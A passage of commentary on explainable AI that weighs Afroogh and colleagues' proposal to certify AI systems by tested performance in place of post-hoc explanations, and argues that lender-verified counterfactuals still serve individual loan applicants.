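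Afroogh and colleagues go further and propose abandoning post-hoc explanations as a way to earn users' trust. Experts would instead test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify those that perform well enough. Researchers would still study how models work, and developers could keep using explanation tools to find faults. They compare this approach to the use of paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials showed that it was effective.

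This would suit many uses of AI, particularly where experts can check the results, and it avoids relying on explanations that most users can't evaluate. The argument against explanations is weaker, though. Afroogh and colleagues describe explanations as either faithful but too complex to understand, or simple but inaccurate. But a counterfactual that the lender has confirmed by running the model is both simple and accurate, as long as nobody infers more from it than the effect of the one change it describes.

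Certification also concerns a system's performance across many cases, whereas a refused applicant wants to know about their own case. Certification wouldn't help someone contest a refusal based on an incorrectly recorded debt.
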